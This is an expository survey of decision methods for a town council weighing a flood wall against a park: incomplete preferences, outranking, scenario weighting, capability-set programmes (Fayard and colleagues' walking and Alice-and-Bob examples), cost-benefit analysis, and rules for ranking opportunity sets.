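The council can also drop additivity and work with a set of utility functions. Standard utility theory assumes completeness, meaning that a person can compare any two options. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a version without this assumption. Aumann (1964) corrected one of its theorems, which was false as stated but holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences. A single utility function can preserve all the comparisons that an indecisive person makes, but it also ranks pairs that the person does not.

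Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok solved this problem in 2004 by using a set of utility functions. In their model, which Kurata and Nakamura (2026) use in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, one act is at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. If two functions rank the acts in opposite orders, the person reserves judgement. The model assumes that the probabilities are known and that every function in the set should count, however few people would defend it.

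Suppose the council is sure that *k₁* and *k₂* are equal but knows only that they lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so it can't tell whether *K* is positive or negative. If *u₁* and *u₂* are the scores divided by 10, the wall's expected utility is 0.54 when both constants are 0.4 and 0.64 when both are 0.6. The park's is about 0.59 and 0.67. Both expected utilities change linearly between these values, so the park is better under every function in the set. The council can choose it without resolving the argument about *f* and *g*.

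The same set does not rank *f* against *g*, but the council is not indifferent between them. If it were, a small improvement to either would make the council prefer it. Suppose *f* improves to give (1, 0.1) or (0.1, 1). Its expected utility rises from 0.4 to 0.46 at one end of the range and from 0.6 to 0.64 at the other, while *g* stays at 0.5, so the council still can't rank them. It might then swap the improved *f* for *g*, and later swap *g* for the original *f*, which is worse than the improved *f* under every function in the set. To avoid this, the council has to remember which acts it has turned down.

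Indecision can also concern probabilities. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) distinguishes indecision about beliefs from indecision about tastes. A council that cannot compare two acts should find out which kind it has, because better flood forecasts can resolve disagreement about the weather but not about how to weigh income against health.

Kurata and Nakamura ask what a group should do when some of its members reserve judgement. Suppose one councillor prefers the park to the wall and another can't decide. The usual unanimity rule doesn't apply, because they don't both rank the park above the wall. But neither judges the wall to be at least as good as the park, and Kurata and Nakamura propose that the group shouldn't either.

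They assume this principle and at least one pair of outcomes that everyone ranks the same way. They then prove that, for every way of picking one utility function from each member's set, the group's set must contain a weighted sum of those functions. The group therefore has to keep any function that all its members consider plausible. Some of the weights may be zero, so the principle does not ensure that each member has influence. The more functions the group has to keep, the fewer acts it can rank.

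### Outranking

Outranking methods, which Bernard Roy pioneered in France in the 1960s, compare acts in pairs without converting all the dimensions into one scale. In Roy's ELECTRE methods, one act outranks another if it is at least as good on dimensions with enough combined weight and not too much worse on any dimension. The weights work like votes and don't express rates of exchange between dimensions.

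For example, suppose plan A scores 6 for health, 6 for income and 2 for mobility, and plan B scores 5, 5 and 9. The dimensions have equal weight. Under the council's rule, a plan outranks another if it scores at least as well on dimensions carrying 60% of the weight, unless it is vetoed for being 5 or more points worse on any dimension. Plan A scores higher on two of the three dimensions, but it is vetoed because it is 7 points worse on mobility. Plan B scores higher on only one. Neither outranks the other, whereas adding up the scores would favour plan B by 19 to 14.

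PROMETHEE, a related family of methods, also considers the size of each lead, so the council has to decide how large a lead must be to count in full. If 1 point is enough, plan A beats plan B by 0.67 to 0.33. If a lead must be at least 5 points to count in full, and smaller leads count proportionally less, plan B wins by 0.33 to 0.13. The council avoids stating trade-offs, but the thresholds can decide the outcome just as weights can, and they may be harder to justify to residents.

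Pairwise majorities can also form a cycle. If three plans score (6, 4, 2), (2, 6, 4) and (4, 2, 6), the second beats the first on two of the three dimensions, the third beats the second on two, and the first beats the third on two. The council then needs a further rule to choose.

Munda (2003), in *Social Multi-Criteria Evaluation*, gives the best reason for accepting incomplete answers. Citizens may legitimately disagree about which common measure should be used to rank public projects, and hiding their disagreement in a formula does not settle it. He supports this with a study of Palermo's water supply, in which a team of engineers, economists and mathematicians compared ways of managing a drought. They used a shared list of economic, social and environmental criteria, which gave them a common language. But they tested the options only against the city's longest recorded drought, which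 lasted four years. Outranking does not itself provide a way to combine results from several possible futures.

### Joining criteria to scenarios

Full multi-attribute utility theory usually requires the probability of every combination of outcomes under every option. Planners facing long-term uncertainty rarely have these probabilities, so they often describe a few scenarios instead. Scenarios resemble states of the world, but they need not cover every possibility or have probabilities. According to *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026), multi-scenario methods score each option in each scenario, combine the scores using probabilities or weights, and choose the option that is best on average or most robust. Fuzzy versions replace exact scores or weights with vague ones.

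Stewart, French and Rios (2013), in *Integrating Multicriteria Decision Analysis and Scenario Planning*, recommend using four to six scenarios based on forces outside the policy maker's control. They object to a common procedure that adds up an option's scores on the criteria within each scenario and then looks for an option whose total varies little across scenarios. With equal weights, *f* scores 0.5 in both scenarios, while *g* scores 1 in one and 0 in the other. The procedure favours *f* for its steady totals, which don't show that *f* leaves one criterion at zero in each scenario.

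Stewart and colleagues instead treat each pair of a criterion and a scenario as a separate criterion with its own weight. Suppose act *f* has scores of (1, 0) on two criteria in scenario 1 and (0, 1) in scenario 2, while act *g* has scores of (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both acts have the same score on the second criterion in each scenario. The choice therefore depends only on whether the first criterion has more weight in scenario 1, where the second is at its worst, or in scenario 2, where the second is at its best. If the first criterion has more weight in scenario 2, *g* ranks higher.

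Additive expected utility does not allow this freedom, because the weight on a pair must equal the probability of the scenario times the weight of the criterion. If the scenarios are equally likely, the first criterion must have the same weight in both, and *f* and *g* tie. Without this restriction, the weights on pairs can vary more freely because they mix how likely a scenario is with how much the criterion matters in it. Suppose income has a weight of 0.4 in a flood year and 0.1 in a dry year. These weights could mean that the council thinks floods have a probability of 0.8 and income matters equally in both years, or that it thinks floods have a probability of 0.2 and income matters 16 times as much in a flood year. Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* finds a similar ambiguity in sets of utility functions, and needs an extra condition to separate probabilities from utilities.

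Combining dimensions and scenarios into pairs makes it easy to forget how likely each scenario is. If the council gives all four pairs of a dimension and a year equal weight, the wall scores 5.75 and the park 5.25. With the actual flood probability of 0.2 and equal weights on health and income, the wall scores 5.9 and the park 6.3. Equal weighting of the pairs amounts to assuming a flood every other year, and the wall wins only because of this assumption. If a new forecast changed the probability of a flood, the council would have to reconsider its weights on the pairs, instead of just redoing the sum with the new probability.

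Additive weights on pairs also cannot represent a general concern for equal results. Let *f′* and *g′* be *f* and *g* with the scenarios swapped. A council that cares about equality might prefer both *g* and *g′* to both *f* and *f′*. Additive weights rule this out, because the scores of *g* and *g′* have the same total as those of *f* and *f′*, namely the sum of all four weights. The multiplicative function with *K* = 1.25 allows this preference, since it gives 0.5 to *g* and *g′* and 0.4 to *f* and *f′*.

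Stewart and colleagues illustrate the method on a larger problem, an invented choice between three farm policies for a developing country: keeping the current crops, introducing genetically modified varieties, or switching to hardier crops. Their four scenarios combine steady or falling rainfall with the presence or absence of genetic contamination. They use three criteria (cost, food production and loss of land), which gives twelve pairs of criterion and scenario.

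For each pair of criterion and scenario, the analyst scores the best policy 100 and the worst 0, then asks how much the improvement from worst to best matters. For food production, the resulting weights across the four scenarios are in the ratio 10 : 8 : 8 : 6. The analyst then compares the three criteria within one scenario to put all the weights on a common scale. Overall, the modified crops score 57.54, the current crops 51.40 and the hardier crops 47.16. Nearly all of the modified crops' points come from food production, where they are best in every scenario, so the result depends heavily on that criterion's weight.

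Durbach tested simplified methods like these with computer simulations, choice experiments and real cases. He found that scenarios approximated multi-attribute utility theory relatively poorly and were mainly useful for showing people what drives the uncertainty. The most promising simplification used quantiles, such as the level that a result has a 5% chance of falling below. Errors in the inputs made all of the simplified methods considerably less accurate. A council that has usable probabilities should therefore keep them and use scenarios to explain the results. Rules for choosing without probabilities, such as comparing worst cases, have separate problems.

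### One outcome in each cell

Like ordinary expected utility, all of these methods assume that an act leads to one outcome in each state or scenario. None of them allows an act to lead to a set of options, such as the wall's (5, 7) and (7, 4) in a dry year.

The council could average the options in the set, as if the household received one at random, but the household chooses its option. The average of (5, 7) and (7, 4) is (6, 5.5). Adding the option (0, 1) lowers the average to (4, 4), although the household is no worse off, since it can ignore the new option.

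A set of utility functions comes closer to what the council needs. For each function, the council could assume that the household picks the highest-ranked being-vector in each state, and then compare the acts. This allows for differences between households and does not count bad options against an act. But each calculation ignores the options that the household would not pick, and to count those, the council needs to work with the capability sets themselves.

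## How can one person's capability set be computed?

The council's second table listed a few options for each household, such as (5, 7) and (7, 4) behind the wall in a dry year, but not how they were obtained. An analyst can't observe these options directly, because each household lives only one of them. In *Capability Theory inspired tools for aiding policy design*, Fayard and colleagues calculate them from the resources a person has and the activities those resources allow. They use a mathematical programme, which consists of variables, limits on those variables, and one or more quantities to maximise.

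### A walk through five junctions

Fayard, Mazri and Tsoukiàs (2021), in *Is the Capability approach a useful tool for decision aiding*, illustrate the method with an example small enough to solve by hand. A resident lives at junction 1 of a street network and wants to go for a walk. She has 10 units of energy and 10 of time, can use each street only once, and has to finish at home. Each street uses some of her energy and time and adds to her scores for beauty and health:

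| Street | Energy | Time | Beauty | Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1–3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 1–4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1–5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2–3 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2–4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3–5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

She has four possible walks. The loop 1–2–3–1 gives her (5, 6) for beauty and health, 1–3–5–1 gives (4, 7), 1–2–4–1 gives (7, 4), and 1–4–5–1 gives (3, 4). Staying at home gives (0, 0). These five being-vectors are her capability set, and the first three form its Pareto frontier. Fayard and colleagues print (6, 6) for the first loop and (5, 6) for the third, but their street values add up to the figures above. With the printed figures, the first loop would dominate the third, yet they place the third on the frontier.

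Small changes in the resident's resources or in the street network can greatly change what she can achieve. With one more unit each of energy and time, she could walk both 1–3–5–1 and 1–2–4–1 and score (11, 11), which dominates everything else she could do. If she instead kept her 10 units of each but street 1–2 closed, her frontier would shrink to (4, 7).

### The general programme

The energy and time columns form a conversion matrix, which shows how much of each resource an activity uses. The beauty and health columns form a transformation matrix, which shows how much an activity adds to each dimension of welfare. The general programme has the same structure:

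Maximise *f*ₕ(*x*) for every welfare dimension *h*, subject to:

- Φₗ(*x*) ≤ *R*ₗ for each private resource *l*
- Φₖ(*x*) ≤ *C*ₖ for each shared resource *k* that people use without using it up
- Φₖ(*x*) ≤ *C*ₖ − *Δ*ₖ for each shared resource *k* that people consume

Here *x* lists how much of each activity the person does. Its entries are 0 or 1 for activities the person either does or doesn't do, and can take any value for activities that come in amounts, such as drawing water. *R*ₗ is how much of a private resource the person has, which may be money, time or knowledge. *C*ₖ is how much of a shared resource is available, and *Δ*ₖ is how much of it other people consume.

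Φₗ(*x*) is the total amount of resource *l* that the person's activities use. In the simplest case, it is the sum *a*₁ₗ*x*₁ + *a*₂ₗ*x*₂ + …, where *a*₁ₗ is the conversion matrix's entry for the first activity and resource *l*. An entry is negative if the activity earns the resource, as work earns money. *f*ₕ(*x*) can be a similar sum, with entries from the transformation matrix. But a sum is not always suitable. For example, swimming, cycling and running may each be good for an unathletic person's health, but doing all three on the same day may cause an injury.

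Conversion factors enter through the two matrices. Sen's two bicycle owners have the same *R*, but the disabled owner needs more time and energy for the same journey, or can't make it at all. The two owners may also differ in how much they benefit from the journey.

Maximising several scores together means finding the Pareto frontier. A common method is to maximise one score while setting a minimum for the others. In the walking example, the analyst first looks for the healiest walk and finds (4, 7). The healthiest walk with a beauty score above 4 is (5, 6), and the healthiest with a score above 5 is (7, 4). No walk has a beauty score above 7, so the search ends. The analyst never has to decide how much beauty is worth in terms of health. In *A framework for expected capability sets*, Fayard and colleagues note that the work typically increases exponentially with the number of dimensions.

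### Roads and groundwater

The shared resources in the programme are commons. Fayard and colleagues take their definition from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. A common is a natural or man-made resource that is hard to keep anyone from using, and each person's use reduces the amount or quality left for others.

A road is a common that people use without using it up. *C* is 1 if the road is open and 0 if it is closed, and each activity that needs the road has a tiny positive entry for it in the conversion matrix. While the road is open, these entries are too small to limit anything. When it is closed, the person's total use of the road must be zero, which rules out every activity that needs it. Other drivers don't reduce *C*, but they cause traffic jams, which the analyst represents by increasing the time that driving takes.

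Groundwater is a common resource that people use up, so each person can have only what the others leave. Suppose an aquifer supplies 100 units a year and four households each draw 20. For any one household, the other three draw 60 in total, so it could draw up to 40, and its capability set includes whatever it could do with 40 units. Each household's set is correct if the others carry on as before, but the four households can't all draw 40, because that would take 160 units.

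The analyst therefore has to predict how much everyone else will use before calculating anyone's set. Yet Fayard and colleagues refuse to predict what citizens will choose. They don't need to predict Alice's choices to calculate her own options, but they do need to predict them to calculate Bob's. An analyst who is unsure how much others will use could repeat the calculation for light and heavy use.

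### How a policy or a disaster enters

A policy or a disaster changes some of the numbers in the programme, and the analyst solves it again:

| Event | Change in the programme |
| --- | --- |
| A new tax | The person has less money (*R* falls) |
| A road toll | Driving uses more money (the conversion matrix changes) |
| A bridge collapses | The bridge is no longer available (*C* goes from 1 to 0) |
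| Neighbours drill more wells | Others consume more groundwater (*Δ* rises) |
| The underground gets more crowded | The same trip is less comfortable (the transformation matrix changes) |

The council could fill in its table this way. The act and the state in each cell determine a household's resources, its access to commons and its two matrices, so with two acts and two states the council needs to solve four programmes for each household. In a flood year under the park plan, for example, the council would set *C* to 0 for the park while it is under water and deduct the cost of repairs from the household's money. Fayard and colleagues compare such scenarios one by one in the 2022 paper and leave the scenarios' probabilities to later work.

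### Alice, Bob, a road and a park

Their main example follows two invented citizens, Alice and Bob, through a 24-hour day. The city consists of their home neighbourhood, a park, the city centre and the place where both work. Alice has a car and Bob does not. Both start the day without money, and the two dimensions of welfare are health and pleasure. Extra constraints ensure that people can do an activity only at a place they have travelled to. The programme for Alice includes these activities:

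| Activity | Health | Pleasure | Money used | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving along one road | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Sleep | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| An hour with family | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Walk in the park | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Run in the park | 6 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Museum | 1 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Doctor | 5 | −2 | 30 | 1 |
| Work | 1 | 1 | −100 | 8 |

Elsewhere in the paper, the run takes one hour instead of two and the visit to the doctor reduces pleasure by 1 point instead of 2, but neither difference affects the results below. For Bob, a run improves health by only 3 points but adds 4 points of pleasure.

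Fayard and colleagues consider two kinds of damage. In one, the direct road between home and work closes, and in the other, the city loses the park. They show the results as graphs, but solving Alice's programme gives the two ends of her frontier:

| Situation | Alice's highest health score | Alice's highest pleasure score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No damage | 25 | 29 |
| Direct road closed | 25 | 25 |
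| Park destroyed | 17 | 29 |

On her healthiest day, Alice sleeps, works, sees the doctor, and walks and runs in the park. She doesn't need the direct road, because she already drives through the park and the city centre. On her most pleasurable day, she drives to work and back and spends 15 hours with her family. If the road closes, she has to drive two more stretches. She loses 2 points from the extra driving itself and another 2 from having one hour less at home. Without the park, she loses the 9 points of health from the walk and the run, but regains 1 by going to the museum.

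Fayard and colleagues conclude that closing the road doesn't affect Bob and does Alice little harm, while losing the park is much more serious, especially for health. This is clearly right for Bob, who loses nothing when the road closes but loses his run without the park. For Alice, neither of the resulting frontiers dominates the other, because she can reach a health score of 25 only if the park survives and a pleasure score of 29 only if the road stays open. The analyst therefore needs more than dominance to rank the frontiers and say that the park matters more to her.

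Bob is unaffected by the road closure partly because Fayard and colleagues simplify by changing only the availability of the closed road. If the diverted cars slowed down his bus, he would lose time too.

The example also shows how easily a programme can produce an unrealistic life. On her most pleasurable day, Alice doesn't sleep, because nine hours with her family are worth 18 points of pleasure and nine hours of sleep only 10. The printed programme also counts public transport against hours of car time. Bob has no car time, so he could never leave home. This must be a slip, since the example depends on his getting around without a car. Both problems are easy to fix, but an analyst would notice them only by reading the plans behind the points on the frontier as well as the scores.

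### The comparison with cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis is the usual way to assess large public investments. The analyst expresses all of a project's effects in money, discounts future ones, and recommends the project if the benefits exceed the costs. If an effect has no market price, the analyst looks for a substitute price, such as what people pay for something similar. Fayard and colleagues observe that hardly anyone thinks the result settles what is right, but almost everyone accepts it as a common basis for discussion.

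According to Fayard and colleagues, the economist Arnold Harberger defended the method by arguing that if benefits exceed costs, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Fayard and colleagues reply that this argument doesn't always hold. The method also treats prices as fixed, so it suits small projects better than ones that transform a city.

In the 2022 paper, Fayard and colleagues use cost-benefit analysis to value the same two losses. For the road, they count only the time people lose by taking a detour, which at €0.11 a minute comes to €3.77 a day. For the park, they use the price of a gym pass to represent exercise and the market value of the carbon the park absorbs to represent clean air, which together come to about €3.75 a day. They conclude that the two losses are equally bad under cost-benefit analysis, whereas their own method shows who loses and what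 they lose.

The figure for the road does not match their description of it. They write that people use the road 1.5 times a day on average and lose 30 minutes each time, which comes to 45 minutes a day, or €4.95 at €0.11 a minute. The printed figure fits their statement that Alice uses the road about eight times a week and Bob never does, since 8 × 30 × €0.11 / 7 is €3.77 a day.

The two losses therefore tie under only one of the two trip counts. Under the other, closing the road costs about a third more than losing the park, so cost-benefit analysis would favor protecting the road first. The two methods' results would then differ more sharply, but the example would no longer show that cost-benefit analysis can't distinguish between the losses.

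Other choices could also break the tie. Fayard and colleagues cite an estimate that saved time makes up 80% of a road's benefits, but they ignore the other 20%. Including it would raise the road's benefit from €3.77 to €4.71. They also take their value of time from a British figure of £0.11 a minute without converting it into euros. For the park, the carbon price reflects its effect on the climate, not how clean the air is for people nearby.

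Two very different losses can be equally bad, so even an exact tie would not be an argument against cost-benefit analysis. The stronger objection is that a single total hides how the losses differ. An analyst could partly answer this by reporting each person's losses separately, which would show that Bob loses nothing when the road closes. Some analysts also give more weight to money that goes to poorer people. But cost-benefit analysis must always price health and time, and those prices determine how much of one is worth how much of the other. The capability method leaves that trade-off to Alice and Bob, so it often fails to give the city a ranking.

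### Which activities to include

Using the price of a gym pass to value the park makes sense only if people could exercise at a gym instead, but Alice's programme has no gym. Suppose there is one in the city centre that she can afford, where an hour's exercise is as good for her health as a run, and a second workout on the same day adds nothing. With the park open, her highest health score is still 25. Without the park, it is 23 instead of 17. Losing the park therefore lowers her highest score by 2 points instead of 8, so much of the loss in the original example comes from leaving out the gym.

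Adding an activity can never make a capability set smaller, because the person can always choose not to do it. An analyst who stops listing activities too early will therefore underestimate what people can do. The analyst will also overestimate the harm from losing something if the missing activities include good substitutes for it. Forgetting a constraint leads the analyst to overestimate what people can do, as in the example of Alice's day without sleep.

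The procedure that Fayard and colleagues illustrate with a park on derelict land should catch omissions like the gym, because the analyst starts with the policy and then adds other activities that affect the same dimensions. But a complete model would take infinite time and money, so they let the analyst decide when to stop. It would be safer to add the most likely remaining substitute before stopping, and to keep extending the model if this changes the comparison between policies.

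### Where the numbers come from

Even this small example has ten kinds of activity, each with two effects on welfare and three on private resources, which makes 50 numbers per person before counting the commons. Fayard and colleagues suggest that many of these can be obtained cheaply. For instance, the price of a cinema ticket is the same for all students. Surveys can show who owns a car or how long someone would take to cycle to work, and experts can estimate what a policy would change. Fayard and colleagues think such data are worth the extra cost. They present their model as a new concept, not a detailed protocol, and expect good methods to come from practical experience.

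The transformation matrix is harder to fill in, because it reflects people's values as well as their circumstances. One suggestion is to ask people how far they agree, from −5 to 5, that an activity would have a great positive impact on a given dimension of their welfare. The programme then adds up these numbers across activities, which is meaningful only if equal steps on the scale stand for equal improvements. The question doesn't ensure this, since someone can answer 4 for running and 2 for walking without believing that one run is worth two walks.

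Fayard and colleagues also propose multi-attribute value theory, in which the analyst asks people to compare improvements. For instance, Alice might judge whether a run helps her health as much as two walks do. Her answers would support adding such benefits together, but the interviews would take longer.

Neither method solves the problem of adaptation. Someone who has given up on getting fit may report that exercise would do little for them, and the programme would then show a small loss when the park disappears. The analyst can check such answers against medical evidence for health, but checking them is much harder for pleasure or self-respect. Following Robeyns, Fayard and colleagues accept that people's scores on subjective dimensions are not fully comparable, so a pleasure score of 29 for Alice and 20 for Bob would not show that Alice has the better options.

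### Is the frontier a capability set?

Fayard and colleagues call the frontier the capability set. They acknowledge that this is only close to the usual meaning, since Sen's sets also include dominated options.

Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, defend leaving out the dominated options. Someone who can walk to work gains no real freedom from also being able to hop there on one leg. They also prove that the frontier has the same dominated region as the full set if the set is bounded and includes its limit points, because for every option there is then one on the frontier that is at least as good on every dimension. Any comparison that depends only on dominated regions therefore gives the same answer for both. Economists who measure freedom by counting options would still object, since for them even a dominated option adds freedom.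 As Sen's example of fasting showed, an option may also look dominated only because the analyst has left out a dimension.

The frontier departs further from Sen because it consists of welfare scores, which don't show what people would be doing. If a day at the museum and a day with family gave Alice the same health and pleasure, they would appear as a single point. Closing the museum would then leave her frontier unchanged, although she could no longer do something she may value. Using pleasure as a dimension also brings back the measure that Sen criticised for making contented but deprived people look well off. Fayard and colleagues note that they treat health and pleasure as capabilities only for simplicity.

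The council could avoid both problems by changing the programme. It could replace pleasure with dimensions such as mobility or taking part in community life, and it could list all the plans that lead to each point. If the museum closed, the list would get shorter even when the frontier stayed the same.

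## How can two capability sets be compared?

Dominance could not rank Alice's day without the direct road against her day without the park, because each offered her something the other did not. Economists have proposed several rules that rank more pairs of capability sets. They usually defend a rule by stating axioms, which are simple conditions that any reasonable ranking should meet, and showing which rules satisfy them.

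### Set dominance

The dominated region of a capability set contains every being-vector that some member of the set matches or exceeds on every dimension. One set weakly dominates another if the second lies inside the first's dominated region. In the town's flood year, the wall's set, {(5, 6), (6, 4)}, dominates the park's, {(4, 3), (2, 5)}. In a dry year, when the wall's set is {(5, 7), (7, 4)} and the park's is {(8, 6), (9, 4)}, neither set dominates.

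Dominance often fails to rank two capability sets. If all scores are independent random numbers and each set has one being-vector, it fails for half of all pairs with two dimensions, 75% with three and 94% with five. Having more options doesn't help, since with two dimensions and two being-vectors in each set, it fails for about 60%. Real scores are not independent, but the acts on a council's final shortlist usually involve trade-offs, which makes dominance even rarer.

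When dominance ranks two sets, the ranking is hard to dispute, because any household that prefers more of each dimension to less can do at least as well with the dominating set, whatever its other tastes. If one set has a being-vector that the other can't match, a household that badly needs those levels of health and income will prefer the first set. Dominance therefore requires agreement among all households that prefer more to less, and a rule that ranks more pairs must either assume more about tastes or value something besides the option the household finally picks.

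### Counting the options

The simplest way to value unchosen options is to count them. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible axioms leave no alternative:

1. All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
2. Two different options offer more freedom than either one alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

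Suppose a resident might get to work by bus, train, bicycle or car. By the first axiom, {bus} ties with {train}. By the third, adding the bicycle to both preserves the tie, so {bus, bicycle} ties with {train, bicycle}. Similarly, {bicycle} ties with {car}, and adding the train to both shows that {train, bicycle} ties with {train, car}. So {bus, bicycle} ties with {train, car}, and the same steps show that any two pairs tie. By the second axiom, {bus, train} ranks above {bus}, so adding the bicycle to both shows that three options rank above two. Repeating these steps for larger sets gives the counting rule.

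Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle", so the theorem is as much a reason to doubt the axioms as to adopt the rule. Sen objected in 1990 that counting ignores how good the options are. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023), in *Freedom Counts*, illustrate the objection with two menus, one offering only a rotten apple and the other only a good one, which the first axiom ranks equally. Counting can also contradict dominance, since it ranks {(1, 2), (2, 1)} above {(9, 9)}.

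The third axiom fails when options are similar. A walk along the river and a bus ride offer equal freedom when each is the resident's only option. If the resident can also walk along the main road in either case, the axiom implies that two walks offer as much freedom as a walk and a bus ride. Fayard and colleagues make the same point with ten ways of walking to work, which arguably offer less freedom than one way of walking and one of cycling.

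Counting options also works poorly when choices are continuous. A household that can vary its overtime by the minute has 60 times as many options as one that can vary it by the hour, though the two may be almost equally free. If overtime can take any value, both households have infinitely many options and counting can't distinguish them. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, finds counting profoundly arbitrary, but he also thinks that requiring the freer set to contain every option in the other leaves too many pairs unranked.

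However, ordinary people do seem to count options when they judge freedom. Ferreira and colleagues showed 4,902 people in ten countries 15 pairs of menus about choosing a hospital, and asked which menu in each pair offered more freedom, which contained the best option and which was better overall. A large majority judged freedom as if they were counting options. When judging which menu was better overall, people relied more on the quality of the options, though they differed a good deal in how.

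The survey also tested whether people value freedom for its own sake, using cases in which a participant thought that one menu offered more freedom but no better best option. Participants preferred the freer menu overall in 48% of these cases, and more than 80% of participants did so at least once. The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it may include people who usually ignored freedom. Options are also unusually easy to count in hypothetical menus that contain only a handful of them. Still, the results make it difficult to claim that people care only about the option they end up with.

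### The best option and the value of flexibility

Standard economics uses a value function *v* to score every being-vector and gives each set the score of its best member. This rule can rank any two sets, but it ignores every option except the best, so the citizen in Sen's example who is left with only option *b* counts as having lost nothing.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, found a reason to keep options open that does not rely on freedom being valuable in itself. He studied people who choose a set now and an option from it later. Such a person has a preference for flexibility if she considers every set at least as good as any of its subsets. Kreps allowed the combination of two sets to be strictly better than either one, which is impossible under the best-option rule.

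He added one further condition. If adding some options to a set brings no gain, then adding them after the set has grown brings no gain either. He proved that a person who satisfies both conditions behaves as if she were uncertain about her own future tastes. With *n* possible tastes, the value of a set *A* is:

*V*(*A*) = *p*₁ · max *u*₁(*a*) + … + *p*ₙ · max *u*ₙ(*a*)

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the first taste, *u*₁ is the utility function for that taste, and max picks out the best option *a* in the set under it. Suppose a person will care only about health or only about income, with equal probability. The set {(8, 2)} is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, and so is {(2, 8)}. The set containing both options is worth 8, because she can choose between them after she learns her taste.

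If the person has only one possible taste, the formula reduces to the best-option rule. It can also reduce to counting options. Suppose there are ten conceivable options, and the person is equally likely to want any one of them, with a utility of 1 for that option and 0 for the rest. A set of three options is then worth 0.3 and a set of four is worth 0.4. Someone who defends counting on grounds of flexibility therefore has to assume that a person is as likely to want a rotten apple as a good one.

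The theorem concerns how people choose, and doesn't prove that they are really uncertain about their tastes. The probabilities also have no firm meaning, because doubling *u*₁ has the same effect on the ranking as doubling *p*₁. For the council, however, the formula has a natural use. The tastes can belong to different households that the council can't tell apart. Suppose a third of households care only about income, a third only about health, and a third value the average of the two:

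| Household cares about | Best score behind the wall, dry year | Best score under the park plan, dry year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income only | 7 | 6 |
| Average of health and income | 6 | 7 |
| Health only | 7 | 9 |
| Average of the three | 6.67 | 7.33 |

The park scores higher. With these three tastes, the wall could score higher in a dry year only if more than half of households cared about income alone. But this calculation treats a point for one household as equal to a point for another, which the council may not be able to justify.

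Foster describes a more cautious rule that needs no probabilities and no comparisons between households. One set offers at least as much "effective freedom" as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's under every taste that the council considers possible. If every ranking of options is a possible taste, this holds only when the first set contains all of the second's options. If the possible tastes are all those that prefer more of each dimension, the rule is the same as set dominance. The council can rank more pairs of sets if it narrows the possible tastes further. For example, if every household ranks options by a weighted sum of their scores, with a weight of at least 0.25 on health, the park's dry-year set offers at least as much effective freedom as the wall's.

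All of these rules except counting ignore an added option that nobody would choose, and none treats an added option as harmful. Ferreira and colleagues cite two laboratory experiments that suggest added options can be harmful. In one, more than a quarter of subjects preferred to remove tempting options from their menu. In the other, people valued a menu less than its best option alone, perhaps because they feared choosing badly. These findings give a council good reason to make options easy to compare, but weaker reason to remove them, since people differ in what tempts them and the subjects in the first experiment decided for themselves what to give up.

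### Distance from a reference point

Wulf Gaertner and Yongsheng Xu developed a family of rules for measuring human development that start from a reference being-vector, such as a poverty threshold or a society's present average. Their *Reference-dependent rankings of sets in characteristics space* (2011) gives axioms for judging how far a set expands from that point in the directions that matter. Fayard and colleagues describe a simplified version for capability sets.

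If the reference point lies outside the dominated region, the person can't reach the threshold on every dimension at once. The score is then negative, and its size is the distance from the reference point to the nearest point it dominates in the region. If the reference point lies inside the region, the score is the radius of the largest quarter circle that fits inside the region when drawn upwards and to the right from that point. A council that accepted Nussbaum's thresholds could therefore see from the sign of the score whether a household can meet them all.

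In their 2025 paper, Fayard and colleagues use three sets that are also convenient for testing this rule:

- *A* has a single option, (10, 3).
- *B* has eight options, which are all the pairs of positive whole numbers that add up to 9, from (1, 8) to (8, 1).
- *C* has two options, (2, 10) and (5, 5).

None of them dominates another. With the ordinary straight-line distance, each wins for one of these reference points:

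| Reference point | Score of *A* | Score of *B* | Score of *C* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 3 | 5.7 | 5 |
| (4, 4) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| (6, 2) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The rule is therefore only as well justified as its reference point. A poverty line that a town has debated in public may be a sound reference point, but a round number in the middle of the scale is not. Distances also depend on units, so changing the health scale from 10 points to 100 can alter the ranking.

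Fayard and colleagues object that the score depends on only one part of the frontier. With a reference point of (4, 4), *C* would still score 1 if it lost (2, 10), although someone who cares mainly about income would miss that option. The analyst could measure the distance to the farthest point the person can reach instead of the nearest limit, but this can reverse the ranking. In one of their examples, the first set's score rises from 1 to 4.03 under the alternative rule, while the second's rises from 2 to only 2.83.

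### Volume

Another approach is to measure the size of the whole dominated region, which is an area with two dimensions and a volume with three. Xu (2004), in *On ranking linear budget sets in terms of freedom of choice*, derived this measure from three axioms. Symmetry means that swapping a set's dimensions gives an equally good set. Monotonicity ranks a set above any smaller set it contains. Invariance of scaling effects keeps the ranking the same when the analyst multiplies all scores on a dimension by a positive number, as when converting metres into feet.

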